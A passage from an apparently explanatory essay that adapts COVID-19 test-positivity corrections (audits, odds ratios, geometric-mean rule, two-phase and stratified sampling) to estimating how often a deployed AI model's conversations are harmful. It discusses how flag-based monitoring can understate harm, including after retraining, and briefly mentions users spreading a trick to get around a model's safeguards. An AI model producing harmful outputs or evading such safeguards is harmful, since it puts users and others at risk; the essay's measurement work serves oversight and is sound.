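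The analyst could split the groups further, for example by known contact with a case, which the Israeli data also record. Each split makes the assumption more believable but requires another population share, and people rarely keep statistics on how many healthy citizens have met an infected person. *From case counts to probability sampling* (Siems and Münnich, 2026) simulated an epidemic in two German districts where testing depended on symptoms and deprivation. Weighting improved on the raw case counts, but the estimates became more biased and more variable when the weighting model differed from the real reasons for testing, particularly if the population shares were also estimates.

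Siems and Münnich conclude that even corrected case counts are unreliable once prevalence passes 3% to 5%. That threshold comes from a disease resembling COVID-19 and depends on its symptoms, so developers can't take reassurance from the fact that harmful conversations are normally much rarer. Their more general objection does apply to AI logs. They say the assumption that testing is unrelated to infection within each group can't be verified, which is true when only the biased data are available.

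### Reweighting by flag channel

Developers can do the same thing with flag channels in place of symptom groups. Unlike epidemiologists, they know each group's share exactly without running a poll, because their software records which conversations a classifier flagged, a rule flagged or a user reported.

Suppose the developer's 20,000 flags come from three channels and its reviewers fall behind, so that they read only 5,000. They read every user report, a fifth of the classifier flags and a tenth of the rule flags:

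| Channel | Flagged | Read | Harmful among those read | Estimated harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier | 12,000 | 2,400 | 144 | 720 |
| Rules | 6,000 | 600 | 12 | 120 |
| User reports | 2,000 | 2,000 | 160 | 160 |
| Total | 20,000 | 5,000 | 316 | 1,000 |

Positivity in the backlog is 316/5,000, or 6.3%. Applying that rate to all 20,000 flagged conversations would give 1,264 harmful ones, which is too many because reviewers concentrated on the channel with the most harm. Scaling up each channel separately gives the correct 1,000.

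This works only if the reviewers chose conversations at random within each channel. In practice they would probably start with the ones the classifier scored highest. If 288 of those 2,400 were harmful, instead of 144, the estimate for the channel would double to 1,440. The developer could avoid this by splitting the channel into score bands and having reviewers read some conversations from each.

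Reweighting also can't estimate how often harmful outputs occur in conversations that no channel flagged. These conversations form a fourth group with a weight of 99.8%, and the reviewers have read none of them. Any correction for flagged logs therefore needs labels for at least some unflagged conversations.

### Learning the ratio from an occasional audit

A random audit could play the part of REACT. Suppose reviewers read 50,000 unflagged conversations drawn at random and find 20 harmful ones. (How to draw such a sample is a subject for later.) The OR has a convenient property here: it is also equal to the odds of harm among reviewed conversations divided by the odds of harm among unreviewed ones. The audit stands in for the unreviewed ones, so

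OR = (1,000/19,000) ÷ (20/49,980) ≈ 132

which is almost exactly right. The developer would not be so sure of it, because 20 is a small number. Allowing for chance, the ratio could be anywhere from about 85 to 215.

The ratio is useful after the month of the audit, since the audit gives that month's number of missed conversations directly. A typical week in the example has 2,500,000 conversations, 5,000 reviews and 250 confirmed harms, for an estimated prevalence of 0.05%. If reviewers confirm 400 harms in 5,000 reviews in a later week, the formula with an OR of 132 gives about 1,650 missed conversations and a prevalence of 0.08%.

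Because the ratio is uncertain, this level could be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.12%. The change from a typical week is much clearer. Prevalence has risen by about 64% whether the true OR is 85 or 215, because the same ratio applies to both weeks. A second audit of 50,000 conversations would show the rise less clearly, because it would find about 33 harmful conversations instead of 20, and a difference of that size could be chance. The flagged log contains far more harmful conversations than any affordable audit, just as England's routine tests found far more infections than REACT did.

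All of this assumes the ratio was the same in both weeks. The extra 150 confirmed harms might instead mean that the flags got better at finding harm, for instance because users started a campaign to report it. The developer would have to rule that out by other means.

Using one ratio for several categories of harm is riskier than using one for several weeks. Suppose that of the 5,000 harmful conversations, 1,000 are about weapons and 4,000 are about fraud. The weapons classifier is good, so reviewers confirm 600 of the weapons conversations, but they confirm only 400 of the fraud conversations. If the developer applies the overall OR of 131 to each category, it will estimate about 2,950 harmful conversations about weapons and 1,950 about fraud. The total is nearly right, but the developer would think weapons were the bigger problem when fraud is four times as common.

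This is the two-town problem again, and it is probably worse for AI than it was for England. A disease causes similar symptoms everywhere in a country, whereas a developer may have a separate classifier for each category of harm, and some categories may have none. The audit is too small to remedy this with a separate ratio for each category, since we would expect it to contain only two of the 400 missed conversations about weapons.

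A developer with limited staff therefore has to choose between auditing often and auditing in detail. Li, Diggle and Blangiardo (2024) provide some evidence on this choice in *Integrating wastewater and randomised prevalence survey data for national COVID surveillance*. They estimated local prevalence in England from the amount of virus in sewage, another plentiful signal that needs to be calibrated against a survey. For this they used survey-based estimates that Nicholson and colleagues had corrected. Without any current survey data, their model tended to put prevalence too low.

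They then compared several schedules for the survey data. For the East Midlands, replacing weekly regional figures with weekly national ones increased the error by about a quarter. Keeping the regional figures but supplying them only every five weeks increased it by more than four-fifths. In seven of the nine regions, losing the weekly updates was worse than losing the regional detail, although in the South East the difference was tiny. Infection rates were changing fast at the time, so this may not apply to a product whose use is more stable. For a fast-changing product, it suggests that frequent audits that sample from all conversations together may be better than rare ones with a large sample for each category.

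The audit reviewers should also apply the same standard as the flagged-log reviewers. If one group is stricter, the OR will also reflect that difference. When the survey and the routine testing use different kinds of test, Nicholson and colleagues add a step that converts one kind of positive into the other. Similarly, a developer could have both groups label some of the same conversations and use those labels to convert between their standards.

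### Why an old ratio stops working

England's OR still held after nine weeks, but a developer can change its flags or its model overnight. When reviewers read every flagged conversation, the OR depends on the share of harmful conversations flagged and the share of harmless ones flagged, so anything that changes either share can change the OR.

In the simplest case, the developer raises its classifier's threshold to save reviewers' time. Suppose flags then fall from 20,000 to 5,000 a month, and confirmed harms fall from 1,000 to 600. The remaining flags are more strongly related to harm, and the true OR rises from 131 to about 310. If the developer continues to use 131, it will estimate about 11,000 harmful conversations, or 0.11%. The reported rate will more than double even though the model's behavior has not changed.

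Lowering the threshold does less damage than raising it, because the developer can still identify the conversations the old threshold would have flagged and apply the old ratio to those alone until the next audit. After raising the threshold, the developer can do this only if it keeps reviewing at least a random sample of the conversations the old threshold would have flagged.

The ratio can also shift even when the developer changes nothing. If a popular television series about a poisoner doubled the number of harmless flags to 38,000, with the same 1,000 confirmed harms, the old ratio would give a prevalence of 0.03% instead of 0.05%. A flu outbreak affects COVID-19 testing in the same way, by sending people with coughs but no COVID-19 to test centres. Siems and Münnich found that out-of-date adjustment data added to the error in their simulations, and Li and colleagues expect that even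 a fairly stable relationship between sewage and prevalence would need recalibrating from time to time. REACT and England's other large random survey have both ended, so they no longer provide new data for recalibration.

A new model is the most serious case, because the resulting error tends to make the developer look better. Suppose the developer trains the next version to refuse the requests that its classifiers recognise. Confirmed harms fall from 1,000 to 200 in 20,000 reviews, but the 4,000 harmful conversations that the flags always missed continue. The true total falls by only 16%, from 5,000 to 4,200. Using the old OR of 131, the developer would estimate fewer than 1,000 and announce a drop of about 80%. The OR has in fact fallen to 25, but the developer can't find this out from the flagged log.

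## Inferring selection from changes in how much is tested

The corrections so far need outside information, such as a survey, population shares or an audit. Changes in the number of tests can sometimes substitute for it. If a health service first tests the people most likely to be infected, each expansion of testing reaches people who are less likely to be infected, so positivity falls, and it falls faster when selection is stronger.

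Suppose a town of 100,000 people can do 1,000 tests a day. It tests the people with the worst symptoms, and 200 of them are positive (20%). The next day a new machine doubles capacity, and 300 of 2,000 tests are positive (15%). The extra 1,000 tests found only 100 infections, a rate of 10%, and the people who are still untested are presumably even less likely to be infected. If 20% of the 2,000 tests had been positive, the extra people would have been as likely to be infected as the first group, which would suggest little selection and a prevalence close to 20%.

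US positivity fell in this way in March 2020. Böttcher and colleagues link its first drop to the expansion of testing capacity, which had been very small.

### Day-to-day changes across US states

Benatia and colleagues turned this idea into the estimates for Illinois and New York that fell inside Manski and Molinari's bounds. Let r(T) be an infected person's chance of getting a test divided by a healthy person's, when there are T tests in total. Then

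positives ÷ negatives = r(T) × (infected ÷ healthy people in the population)

When most tests are negative, the left-hand side is close to positivity. Taking logarithms gives

log(positivity) ≈ log r(T) + log(infected ÷ healthy)

The last term is unknown, but it can't change much from one day to the next, so subtracting yesterday's equation from today's removes it. The remainder shows how selection changes with the number of tests.

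Benatia and colleagues assumed that r(T) starts high and declines exponentially towards 1 as testing expands. They fitted this curve to daily figures from the US states and Washington, DC, for 31 March to 7 April 2020, then extended it to the point where a state tests its whole population. No selection is possible when everyone is tested, so the positivity the curve predicts at that point is the prevalence.

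For 7 April, this gives 7.6% in New Jersey (95% interval 3.6% to 16.1%), where positivity was 56%, and 0.3% in Wyoming (0.1% to 0.6%), where positivity was 7.9%. Nationally, there were 12 infections for every identified case. The ratio ranged from 8.7 in New York to 19.4 in Oklahoma. New York had tested more than 2% of its population by 12 April, and Oklahoma had tested less than 0.6%. Differences in testing also hid differences in infection. Michigan and Rhode Island had similar numbers of confirmed cases per person, but Michigan had about twice as many infections.

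The method assumes that daily changes in testing are unrelated to changes in prevalence. Prevalence has little time to change in one day, and the results barely changed when Benatia and colleagues allowed each state its own trend in infections. But people also seek tests because they feel ill. In *Combining data streams to understand acute respiratory infection spread*, Dushoff (2025) explains that if testing rises and positivity stays level, the conclusion depends on why testing rose. There is no evidence of a rise in infections if tests have become available in more places, but infections have gone up if people want tests because they have symptoms.

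If testing expands because COVID-19 is spreading, positivity falls less than it would from the extra testing alone, so selection looks weaker than it is and the estimated prevalence is too high. A flu outbreak has the opposite effect because it brings in more people without COVID-19.

Reporting habits could also distort the slope. North Carolina's recorded positivity for 7 April was 98.6%, which is hard to believe. If a state reports positives every day but negatives in batches, positivity will drop whenever a batch arrives, even without selection. Benatia and colleagues left out days with positivity above 50%, which lowered New York's estimate from 7.5% to 6.2%. This removes the days when negatives were missing but keeps the days when they arrived in bulk.

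The best check on the estimates is a comparison with antibody surveys in 14 places, mostly US states. The median difference was 23%, and the correlation was 0.88. The comparison is rough because antibodies show past infections and the surveys took place up to several weeks later. The estimates also had a correlation of 0.88 with excess deaths, which shows that the method ranked the states well but doesn't test whether it got the level right.

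### The geometric-mean rule

Chiu and Ndeffo-Mbah proposed a simpler correction in *Using test positivity and reported case rates to estimate state-level COVID-19 prevalence*. They assume that positivity overstates prevalence by a factor that depends only on the testing rate:

positivity ÷ prevalence = (T/N)^−k

where k is between 0 and 1. If k is 0, there is no bias and positivity equals prevalence. If k is 1, everyone infected gets tested and the confirmed rate equals prevalence. If k is ½, the equation rearranges to

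p = √(C/T × C/N) = C/√(T × N)

which is the geometric mean of positivity and the confirmed rate. Since positivity is too high and the confirmed rate too low, a value in between makes sense. (Strictly, p here is the prevalence of undiagnosed infections, and Chiu and Ndeffo-Mbah add recent confirmed cases to get the total.)

They estimated k at 0.54 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.67) by comparing the model's predictions with antibody surveys of US states, so the simple geometric mean is a reasonable approximation. The model also predicted later surveys not used for fitting, with an R² of 0.80 and a typical error of about 30%. This test is somewhat easy because antibody surveys measure a cumulative total, much of which dates from before the test period, and the model has a separate starting value for each state to allow for infections missed early in the pandemic.

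Under this model, positivity in the US overstated prevalence by a factor of 61 in April 2020, a factor that fell to 15 in December as testing expanded. A positivity of 5% would therefore imply an undiagnosed prevalence of about 0.08% in April and 0.33% in December.

The rule is also useful when confirmed cases and positivity move in opposite directions. In May 2020, cases rose in Minnesota, Virginia and Wisconsin while positivity fell. In December, cases fell in Kentucky and Tennessee while positivity rose. The rule divides C by the square root of T, so doubling the number of tests should produce about 41% more positives if prevalence is constant. By this standard, the extra cases in May came from extra testing, and Chiu and Ndeffo-Mbah estimate that prevalence was flat or falling. In December, testing had declined, and they estimate that prevalence was flat or rising. They had no random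 surveys of current infections to confirm either result.

### Thresholds for positivity

Governments often used positivity on its own. New York City closed schools under a "3% rule", and Washington state included a 10% threshold in its reopening plan. The best-known threshold, 5%, comes from WHO's *Public health criteria to adjust public health and social measures* (2020), which treated two weeks below 5% as one sign that an epidemic was under control.

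Chiu and Ndeffo-Mbah object that this advice was only meant for sentinel sites, which are selected clinics that test patients with flu-like illness. Positivity is more informative there because the clinics keep testing the same kind of patient. The objection is slightly too strong, since WHO also gave the 5% figure for testing in general, provided that surveillance of suspected cases was comprehensive, with around one test per 1,000 people a week. WHO also warned that trends are only meaningful if the testing strategy stays the same, so a government that applied the threshold while rapidly expanding its testing was ignoring that warning.

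In 2021, CDC's *Guidance for Implementing COVID-19 Prevention Strategies* told communities to rate their risk on a four-level scale by both positivity and cases per person, and to act on the higher rating. Chiu and Ndeffo-Mbah, in *Calibrating COVID-19 Community Transmission Risk Levels to Reflect Infection Prevalence*, compared these levels with modelled prevalence. Except at the highest level, positivity alone classified fewer than 20% of communities correctly. One of the models was their own and assumes that positivity is biased, but an independent model gave similar results.

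A positivity target would be even worse for AI logs, because a developer that promised to keep positivity below 5% could do so just by loosening its classifier.

### Later tests of the rule

In *Estimating actual SARS-CoV-2 infections from secondary data*, Rauch, Schenk and colleagues (2024) applied the rule to Austria from April 2020 to December 2022. They refitted k and got about 0.40. With this value, the rule's estimates agreed well with those from deaths and from virus in sewage. However, they had calibrated all three methods to the same four estimates of past or current infections, so some agreement was inevitable.

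Rauch and colleagues liked the rule's simplicity and found that one value of k worked across all the virus variants. But they found the rule sensitive to k and to the number of tests. A change in how Austria counted tests around 1 January 2021 disturbed the estimates for that period.

*An intuitive heuristic for interpreting COVID-19 test positivity and cases per capita* (Burstein, Famulare and Thakkar, 2021) examines 15 regions of Washington state. Its transmission model estimates 14 infections per reported case when regions did at most 4 weekly tests per 1,000 people, and about 2.5 when they did 18 or more. The ratio falls more steeply than the geometric-mean rule predicts. The paper suggests multiplying cases by about 3 when testing is widespread, and advises against using its multipliers below 6 tests per 1,000, where the results become unstable.

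Home testing then kept many results out of the official counts. Among US participants in *Unreported SARS-CoV-2 Home Testing and Test Positivity*, home tests made up more than 80% of all tests by summer 2022. Health agencies had no system for collecting positive home results, according to *"Boosting" Surveillance for a More Impactful Public Health Response*. Positivity in official tests still roughly matched positivity at home, although the two were starting to diverge.

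The rule can fail even when positivity is stable. If 80% of tests and 80% of positives disappear from the record, positivity stays the same but the confirmed rate falls by 80%. The geometric mean of the two falls by 55%, even though infections have not changed. An AI developer's estimate would fall in the same way if business customers began to moderate their own conversations and stopped passing on the results.

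### Applying the rule to conversations

For the invented developer, the rule gives √(5% × 0.01%) = 0.22%, or about 22,000 harmful conversations. The true number is 5,000, so the estimate is about 4.5 times too high.

The rule fails because its exponent describes how Americans got tested in 2020, and a classifier may select harmful conversations much more strongly or weakly than that. These counts would give the right answer only if k were 0.74. When reviewers see so few conversations, small differences in k change the estimated prevalence a lot. The American estimate of k, 0.54, gives a prevalence of 0.17%, and the Austrian estimate, 0.40, gives 0.42%.

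The geometric mean also depends on the unit of time. Chiu and Ndeffo-Mbah measure T/N in tests per person per day. If they used tests per week, T/N would be seven times larger and the geometric mean 2.6 times larger for the same epidemic. The developer's review rate of 0.2% has no unit of time, because reviewers see each conversation at most once, so there is no reason to expect an exponent fitted to daily testing rates to work for it.

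Burstein and colleagues' multipliers do no better. Their low-testing multiplier for positivity gives 0.16%, while their multiplier for cases gives 0.04%, which happens to be close to the truth. The developer would have no way to tell which estimate was closer, and it reviews only 2 conversations per 1,000, well below the minimum that Burstein and colleagues recommend.

### Varying the flag threshold at random

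A developer can measure its own slope, instead of borrowing one, by randomly assigning each conversation to either the normal flag threshold or a looser one. Harm would then be equally common in both groups, apart from chance, so Benatia and colleagues' main assumption would hold by design. Ordinary changes in the number of reviews are less trustworthy because reviews and harm can rise together. For example, reviewers might read more conversations in a week when a new trick for getting around the model's safeguards is spreading.

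The developer could also vary the review budget at random, as long as reviewers start with the conversations that the classifier scores highest. If reviewers instead choose at random among flagged conversations, a larger budget leaves positivity unchanged, so there is no slope to measure. In either design, the change should affect only what reviewers see. If the looser threshold also blocked more replies, it would change the number of harmful outputs.

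Suppose the looser threshold flags twice as many conversations. Scaled up to the whole month, the results are 1,000 harmful conversations in 20,000 reviews at the normal threshold and 1,250 in 40,000 at the looser one. Positivity falls from 5% to 3.1%, which corresponds to k = 0.68. Using this exponent, the developer would estimate a prevalence of 0.074%, or 7,400 harmful conversations. That is still too high, but much closer to the true number than 22,000.

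If each threshold applied to half of the conversations, reviewers would find about 500 harmful ones in one group and 625 in the other. Chance variation in these counts could put the estimated total anywhere from 2,600 to 21,000.

The developer can narrow the range to between 5,200 and 10,600 by using the looser group alone. It can identify which of the 625 harmful conversations the normal threshold would also have flagged, and so compare the two thresholds on the same conversations. Random assignment is still necessary to make the group representative of all conversations. The range accounts for chance but not for having chosen the wrong curve, and the true number, 5,000, is just below it.

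### From 0.2% reviewed to 100%

The experiment shows what happens when reviews increase from 0.2% to 0.4% of conversations. The developer needs to know what would happen if they increased to 100%, and many curves pass through the same two points. Here are three:

| Assumption | Harmful conversations found in 80,000 reviews | Estimated total |
|---|---:|---:|
| The selection odds ratio stays constant | 1,420 | 1,600 |
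| Each doubling of reviews finds 250 more | 1,500 | 3,200 |
| Each doubling of reviews finds 25% more | 1,560 | 7,400 |

All three curves fit the experiment perfectly, but their estimated totals differ by a factor of more than four. Doubling the reviews again would help only a little, because the three predictions for 80,000 reviews are so close that random variation could easily hide the difference between neighbouring rows. Reviewers would also still have seen only 0.8% of the conversations.

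Researchers have not agreed on a curve for diseases either. Zhao's *Improving Infectious Disease Prevalence Estimation and Parameter Inference* describes three ways to link prevalence to test numbers and positivity. One uses odds ratios, and Zhao has demonstrated it on simulated data as a proof of concept.

Benatia and colleagues accept that their estimates depend on the observed relationship continuing to hold as testing expands to everyone. By 12 April 2020, no state had done more than 24 tests per 1,000 people in total, and the daily numbers in their model were much smaller. Chiu and Ndeffo-Mbah likewise can't guarantee that their results extend to much higher testing rates. Results from both methods roughly matched antibody surveys, which gives some reason to trust them. Campbell, de Valpine and colleagues (2020) faced a similar problem in *Bayesian adjustment for preferential testing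 in estimating infection fatality rates*. They call it an open question whether one can estimate how deadly the virus was without specific knowledge of how strong preferential testing is, and their own estimate for Europe uses antibody surveys as well as official counts.

Extrapolation is even riskier when the classifier completely misses a kind of harm. Suppose the month also contained 10,000 harmful conversations of a type unrelated to the classifier's score. Reviewers would find about 20 of them in the first 20,000 reviews and another 20 in the next 20,000. The estimate from the third curve would rise from 7,400 to 8,400, while the true total would triple to 15,000. The slope measures how quickly harm declines as scores fall, so it is little help in estimating harm unrelated to the score.

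Applying the looser threshold to half of the conversations requires 10,000 extra reviews. If reviewers instead read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations, they would find only about four harmful ones in the original example. The estimated total could then range from about 2,100 to 11,200. This range is wider than the one from the looser threshold, but it doesn't depend on the shape of any curve. If the logs also contained the 10,000 unrecognised harmful conversations, reviewers would find about 14 instead of four.

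## Sampling the conversations that nobody flagged

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations reveals far more about the deployment rate than reviewing flagged ones, even though it finds fewer harmful conversations. In the running example, 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations contain about four harmful ones, while 10,000 flagged conversations contain about 500. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives a formula that shows how much more informative the random sample is.

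### How much a skewed log is worth

Meng wanted to know whether a non-random dataset covering 80% of a population is better than a random sample of 5%, a question that a US Census Bureau official had raised. The answer depends on an identity for the error of a sample average:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the population. ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between a member's value and whether that member is in the sample.

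The formula comes from assigning each conversation two variables. The first is 1 if the conversation is harmful and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if reviewers read it and 0 if not. Positivity minus prevalence equals the covariance of these variables divided by f. The covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, σ and √(f(1 − f)), so dividing by f gives ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ. This is algebra, so it holds for any sample, random or not, provided the labels are correct.

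In the example, f is 0.002, so the middle term is 22.3, and σ is √(0.0005 × 0.9995), or 0.0224. Positivity is 5% and the prevalence is 0.05%, a difference of 0.0495. So

0.0495 = ρ × 22.3 × 0.0224

and ρ is about 0.1.

In a simple random sample, ρ is zero on average, and chance typically moves it by only about 1/√N, which is 0.0003 for ten million conversations. The flags produce a correlation about 300 times as large, though it would count as weak in most fields. The error in positivity is therefore about 300 times the typical error from a random sample of 20,000.

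We can also ask how large a simple random sample would have to be to have the same mean squared error. This effective sample size is

f ÷ ((1 − f) × ρ²) ≈ 0.2

The positivity of 20,000 reviews is therefore a less accurate direct estimate of prevalence than a single random conversation. Someone who read one random conversation would estimate 0% if it was harmless and 100% if it was harmful. That estimate would be off by only 0.05 percentage points in 1,999 cases out of 2,000. Even including the one case where it is off by almost 100 points, its root mean squared error is 2.2 points, less than half of positivity's error.

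Correlations much smaller than 0.1 still distort estimates in large populations. Using a survey of voters in the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people's reports that they would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would give an estimate no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400.

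### Big datasets in the pandemic

*Statistical Paradoxes in Coronavirus Case-Counts* (Dempsey, 2020) extended the formula to allow for test errors and applied it to Indiana, which ran 95,879 tests from 25 to 29 April 2020. A random-sample survey over the same days estimated that 1.81% of people had active infections. If infected people were 1.5 times as likely as others to get a test, the 95,879 results would estimate the infection rate about as accurately as 168 error-free tests of randomly chosen people.

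The figure of 1.5 is an assumption, and a mild one compared with the ratio of 105 in the running example. More tests with the same bias leave the error unchanged, so a million tests would also have been worth about 168. Dempsey gets 1,025 by assuming that the ratio falls to 1.2 while testing expands, and almost all of the gain comes from the lower ratio.

Vaccination surveys provide a better check, because health authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki et al., 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with the CDC's figures for first doses. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. The Axios-Ipsos online panel had only about 1,000 responses per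 round, but Ipsos had recruited its members by post from a random sample of addresses. Its estimate was 4.2 points off by mid-May, and its 95% intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

In April 2021, a week of responses to the Facebook survey gave an estimate about as accurate as fewer than 10 random responses would. The estimate was badly wrong, yet its margins of error were too small to see on a chart. The survey's weights did not adjust for education, and it under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points. Bradley and colleagues think that differences in education and race explain only part of the error.

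The two big surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, because their errors were only a few percentage points in January and grew from there. A biased source might still show the trend correctly if its bias were constant.

Two surveys in India had a similar problem. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares them. The one with a median sample size of 25,000 overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average, and the one with a median of 2,700 overestimated it by 14. Surveys with modest samples can be inaccurate too. In *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, which covers 34 German surveys, the median error was 9.8 points for people aged 18 to 59.

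### Two-phase sampling

The flagged log is still useful because reviewers read every flagged conversation, so the developer knows exactly how many of those were harmful. The developer goes wrong only if it treats these conversations as representative of the other 9,980,000.

Epidemiologists have long used two-phase surveys, which avoid this mistake. A large sample of people answers a short screening questionnaire, and a smaller group, chosen partly by their answers, gets a full diagnostic assessment. The design suits psychiatric surveys because a proper diagnosis takes a long interview. In the developer's case, flagging corresponds to the screening questionnaire and review to the diagnostic assessment.

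The share of positive results in the second phase overstates prevalence, as in any preferential testing. Alonzo and Pepe call this verification bias in *Estimating Disease Prevalence in Two-Phase Studies* (2003). They compared several ways of removing it and used their preferred one to examine depression among adolescents in the Great Smoky Mountain Study.

The simplest correction is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which weights each assessed case by the inverse of its probability of selection. Suppose the developer reviews all 20,000 flagged conversations and 10,000 of the others, drawn at random. A flagged conversation is certain to be selected, so it counts once. An unflagged one has a chance of 1 in 998, so it counts 998 times. If reviewers find four harmful conversations among the 10,000, the estimated total is

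1,000 × 1 + 4 × 998 = 4,992

or 0.05% of all conversations. The weighting works because each harmful unflagged conversation adds 998 to the total in one draw out of 998 and nothing in the rest, so it adds 1 on average. Every conversation needs a known chance of selection above zero, but the flags don't need to be any good.

The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only four cases. The 95% interval for the expected count is about 1.1 to 10.2, which gives the earlier range of 2,100 to 11,200 harmful conversations, or 0.02% to 0.11%. This is still much narrower than the range of 0.01% to 5% that the three counts allowed under testing monotonicity.

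A developer that draws its own sample knows the selection probabilities exactly, but sometimes an analyst has to estimate them. Dempsey used Indiana's random sample and a survey of symptoms to estimate how likely different kinds of people were to get an ordinary test, then weighted each ordinary test result by the inverse of that probability. This gets more information from existing data, but the weights are wrong if the model of who gets tested is wrong.

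In nearly every survey of people, some of those selected don't take part. Indiana contacted 15,495 residents for its random sample, and only 3,658 ended up in it. The developer doesn't have this problem with conversations, but its estimate doesn't cover any that it has deleted or has promised a customer not to store, because those can't be selected.

### Measuring what the flags miss

The same audit estimates recall, the share of harmful conversations that the flags catch. In the example, the flags catch 1,000 of an estimated 4,992 harmful conversations, or 20%, with an interval of 9% to 48%. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) considers how Reddit could report recall under the European Union's law on online platforms. It recommends stratified sampling because a simple random sample large enough to measure recall could be a disproportionate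 burden for companies.

In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Facebook (2021) reports that its systems originally found 23.6% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it, and that this share had risen to over 97%. But this figure leaves out posts that neither the systems nor users found, so Facebook called prevalence its most important metric. Its parent company's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (Meta, 2026) announces that the next reports will reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence.

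Researchers studying AI conversations often check only the flagged cases. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for eight kinds of AI behaviour that may contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to be conscious. They ran the detectors on several collections of conversations and, where feasible, had people check the flagged responses. These checks measure how often a flag is right, but they can't measure recall or prevalence, as Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge.

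Nearly all unflagged conversations are harmless, but there are so many that leaving them unlabelled can miss many harmful ones. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a system for estimating how many records in a database meet a given criterion. For rare criteria, it assumes that matching records score above a threshold. In a sample of 1.37 million records below the threshold, 99.58% did not match. That is a good result for many purposes, but if the other 0.42% were the rate of harm among the developer's unflagged conversations, about 42,000 of them would be harmful, more than eight times the true total in the example.

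### The cost of reading every flag

Shrout and Newman (1989) worked out the best two-phase design for a fixed budget when everyone who screens positive must get the full assessment. They compared it with skipping the screening and spending the whole budget on full assessments. For a given prevalence and screening accuracy, the better choice depends on how much screening costs relative to a full assessment.

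Screening adds almost no expense for an AI developer, because the classifiers run on every conversation anyway. The expensive part is requiring reviewers to read every flagged conversation. In the example, reviewing 20,000 flagged conversations and 10,000 random ones gives an estimate with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 2,000 harmful conversations. Ignoring the flags and reviewing 30,000 conversations drawn at random from all ten million would lower the standard error to about 1,290. The best split for measuring prevalence, about 640 flagged and 29,360 unflagged conversations, would lower it to about 1,180.

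A developer has other reasons to read flagged conversations, such as banning users who plan violence, so it doesn't have to count them toward the number it can read to estimate the rate of harmful outputs. But an outside auditor who can read 30,000 conversations and only wants to estimate that rate should choose nearly all of them from those that nobody flagged.

### Sampling some scores more heavily

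Classifier scores can make the audit of unflagged conversations more efficient. Suppose 200,000 of these conversations scored just below the threshold for a flag and contain 3,000 of the 4,000 missed cases. The other 9,780,000 have low scores and contain the remaining 1,000. In a stratified audit, reviewers draw a separate random sample from each group, or stratum, and the developer scales up each result separately.

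With 10,000 labels, the standard error of the estimated number of harmful conversations depends on how reviewers divide their work:

| Design | Labels near the threshold | Labels at low scores | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple random sample | about 200 | about 9,800 | 2,000 |
| Equal split | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,440 |
| Optimal split | 2,000 | 8,000 | 1,230 |
| Nearly all near the threshold | 9,500 | 500 | 4,430 |

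The optimal split puts 80% of the labels in the low-score stratum, although it holds only a quarter of the missed cases and reviewers will find almost no harmful conversations there. This split follows from Neyman allocation, which gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. The stratum near the threshold has 200,000 conversations, of which 1.5% are harmful. Its standard deviation is 0.122, so the product is about 24,000. In the low-score stratum, 0.01% are harmful and the standard deviation is only 0.0101, but the stratum is 49 times as large, so the product is about 99,000.

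Under the optimal split, a harmful conversation found near the threshold represents 100 conversations, while one found at a low score represents more than 1,200. If reviewers happen to find one more or one fewer near the threshold, the estimate barely changes, but one more or one fewer at low scores changes it by about a quarter.

In the last row of the table, the developer concentrates the review on conversations that are most likely to be harmful. Reviewers find about 140 harmful conversations, far more than under any other design, yet the standard error is more than twice that of a simple random sample. In 19 audits out of 20, they find no harmful conversations among those with low scores. The estimated total in those audits is about 4,000, with an ordinary 95% interval of about 3,500 to 4,500, which excludes the true figure of 5,000.

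To bring the standard error down to 800, a fifth of the number of missed cases, the developer would need about 62,000 labels with a simple random sample, but about 24,000 with a stratified sample that uses the optimal split.

The best way to split labels among strata varies a lot between applications. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of a language model's answers to exam questions, stratified by how confident the model said it was. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points for an equal split, 2.46 for a split in proportion to stratum size, and 2.41 for the optimal split.

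In the running example, allocating labels in proportion to stratum size would be almost useless, with a standard error of about 1,990, while an equal split does fairly well. When both outcomes are common, as in Choi and colleagues' audit, where the model got about 80% of the questions right, standard deviations don't vary much between strata, so size matters most in allocating labels. With the rare outcome in the running example, one stratum's standard deviation is twelve times the other's. A developer estimating the rate of a rare outcome therefore shouldn't copy an allocation from an audit of a common one.

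### Weighting by a continuous score

Dobi and colleagues' system at Pinterest uses each item's risk score directly, without dividing the items into strata. Each day it draws a sample in which an item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its number of views times its risk score plus a small constant. The formula includes views because Pinterest measures prevalence by views. Facebook (2019) justifies this measure in *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* on the grounds that content does harm by being seen, and some posts are seen far more than others. The constant gives even the least suspicious items some chance of selection. The system then weights each labelled item by the inverse of its selection probability.

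Weighting by both views and risk score, rather than by views alone, raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas. Dobi and colleagues don't publish the prevalence of violations.

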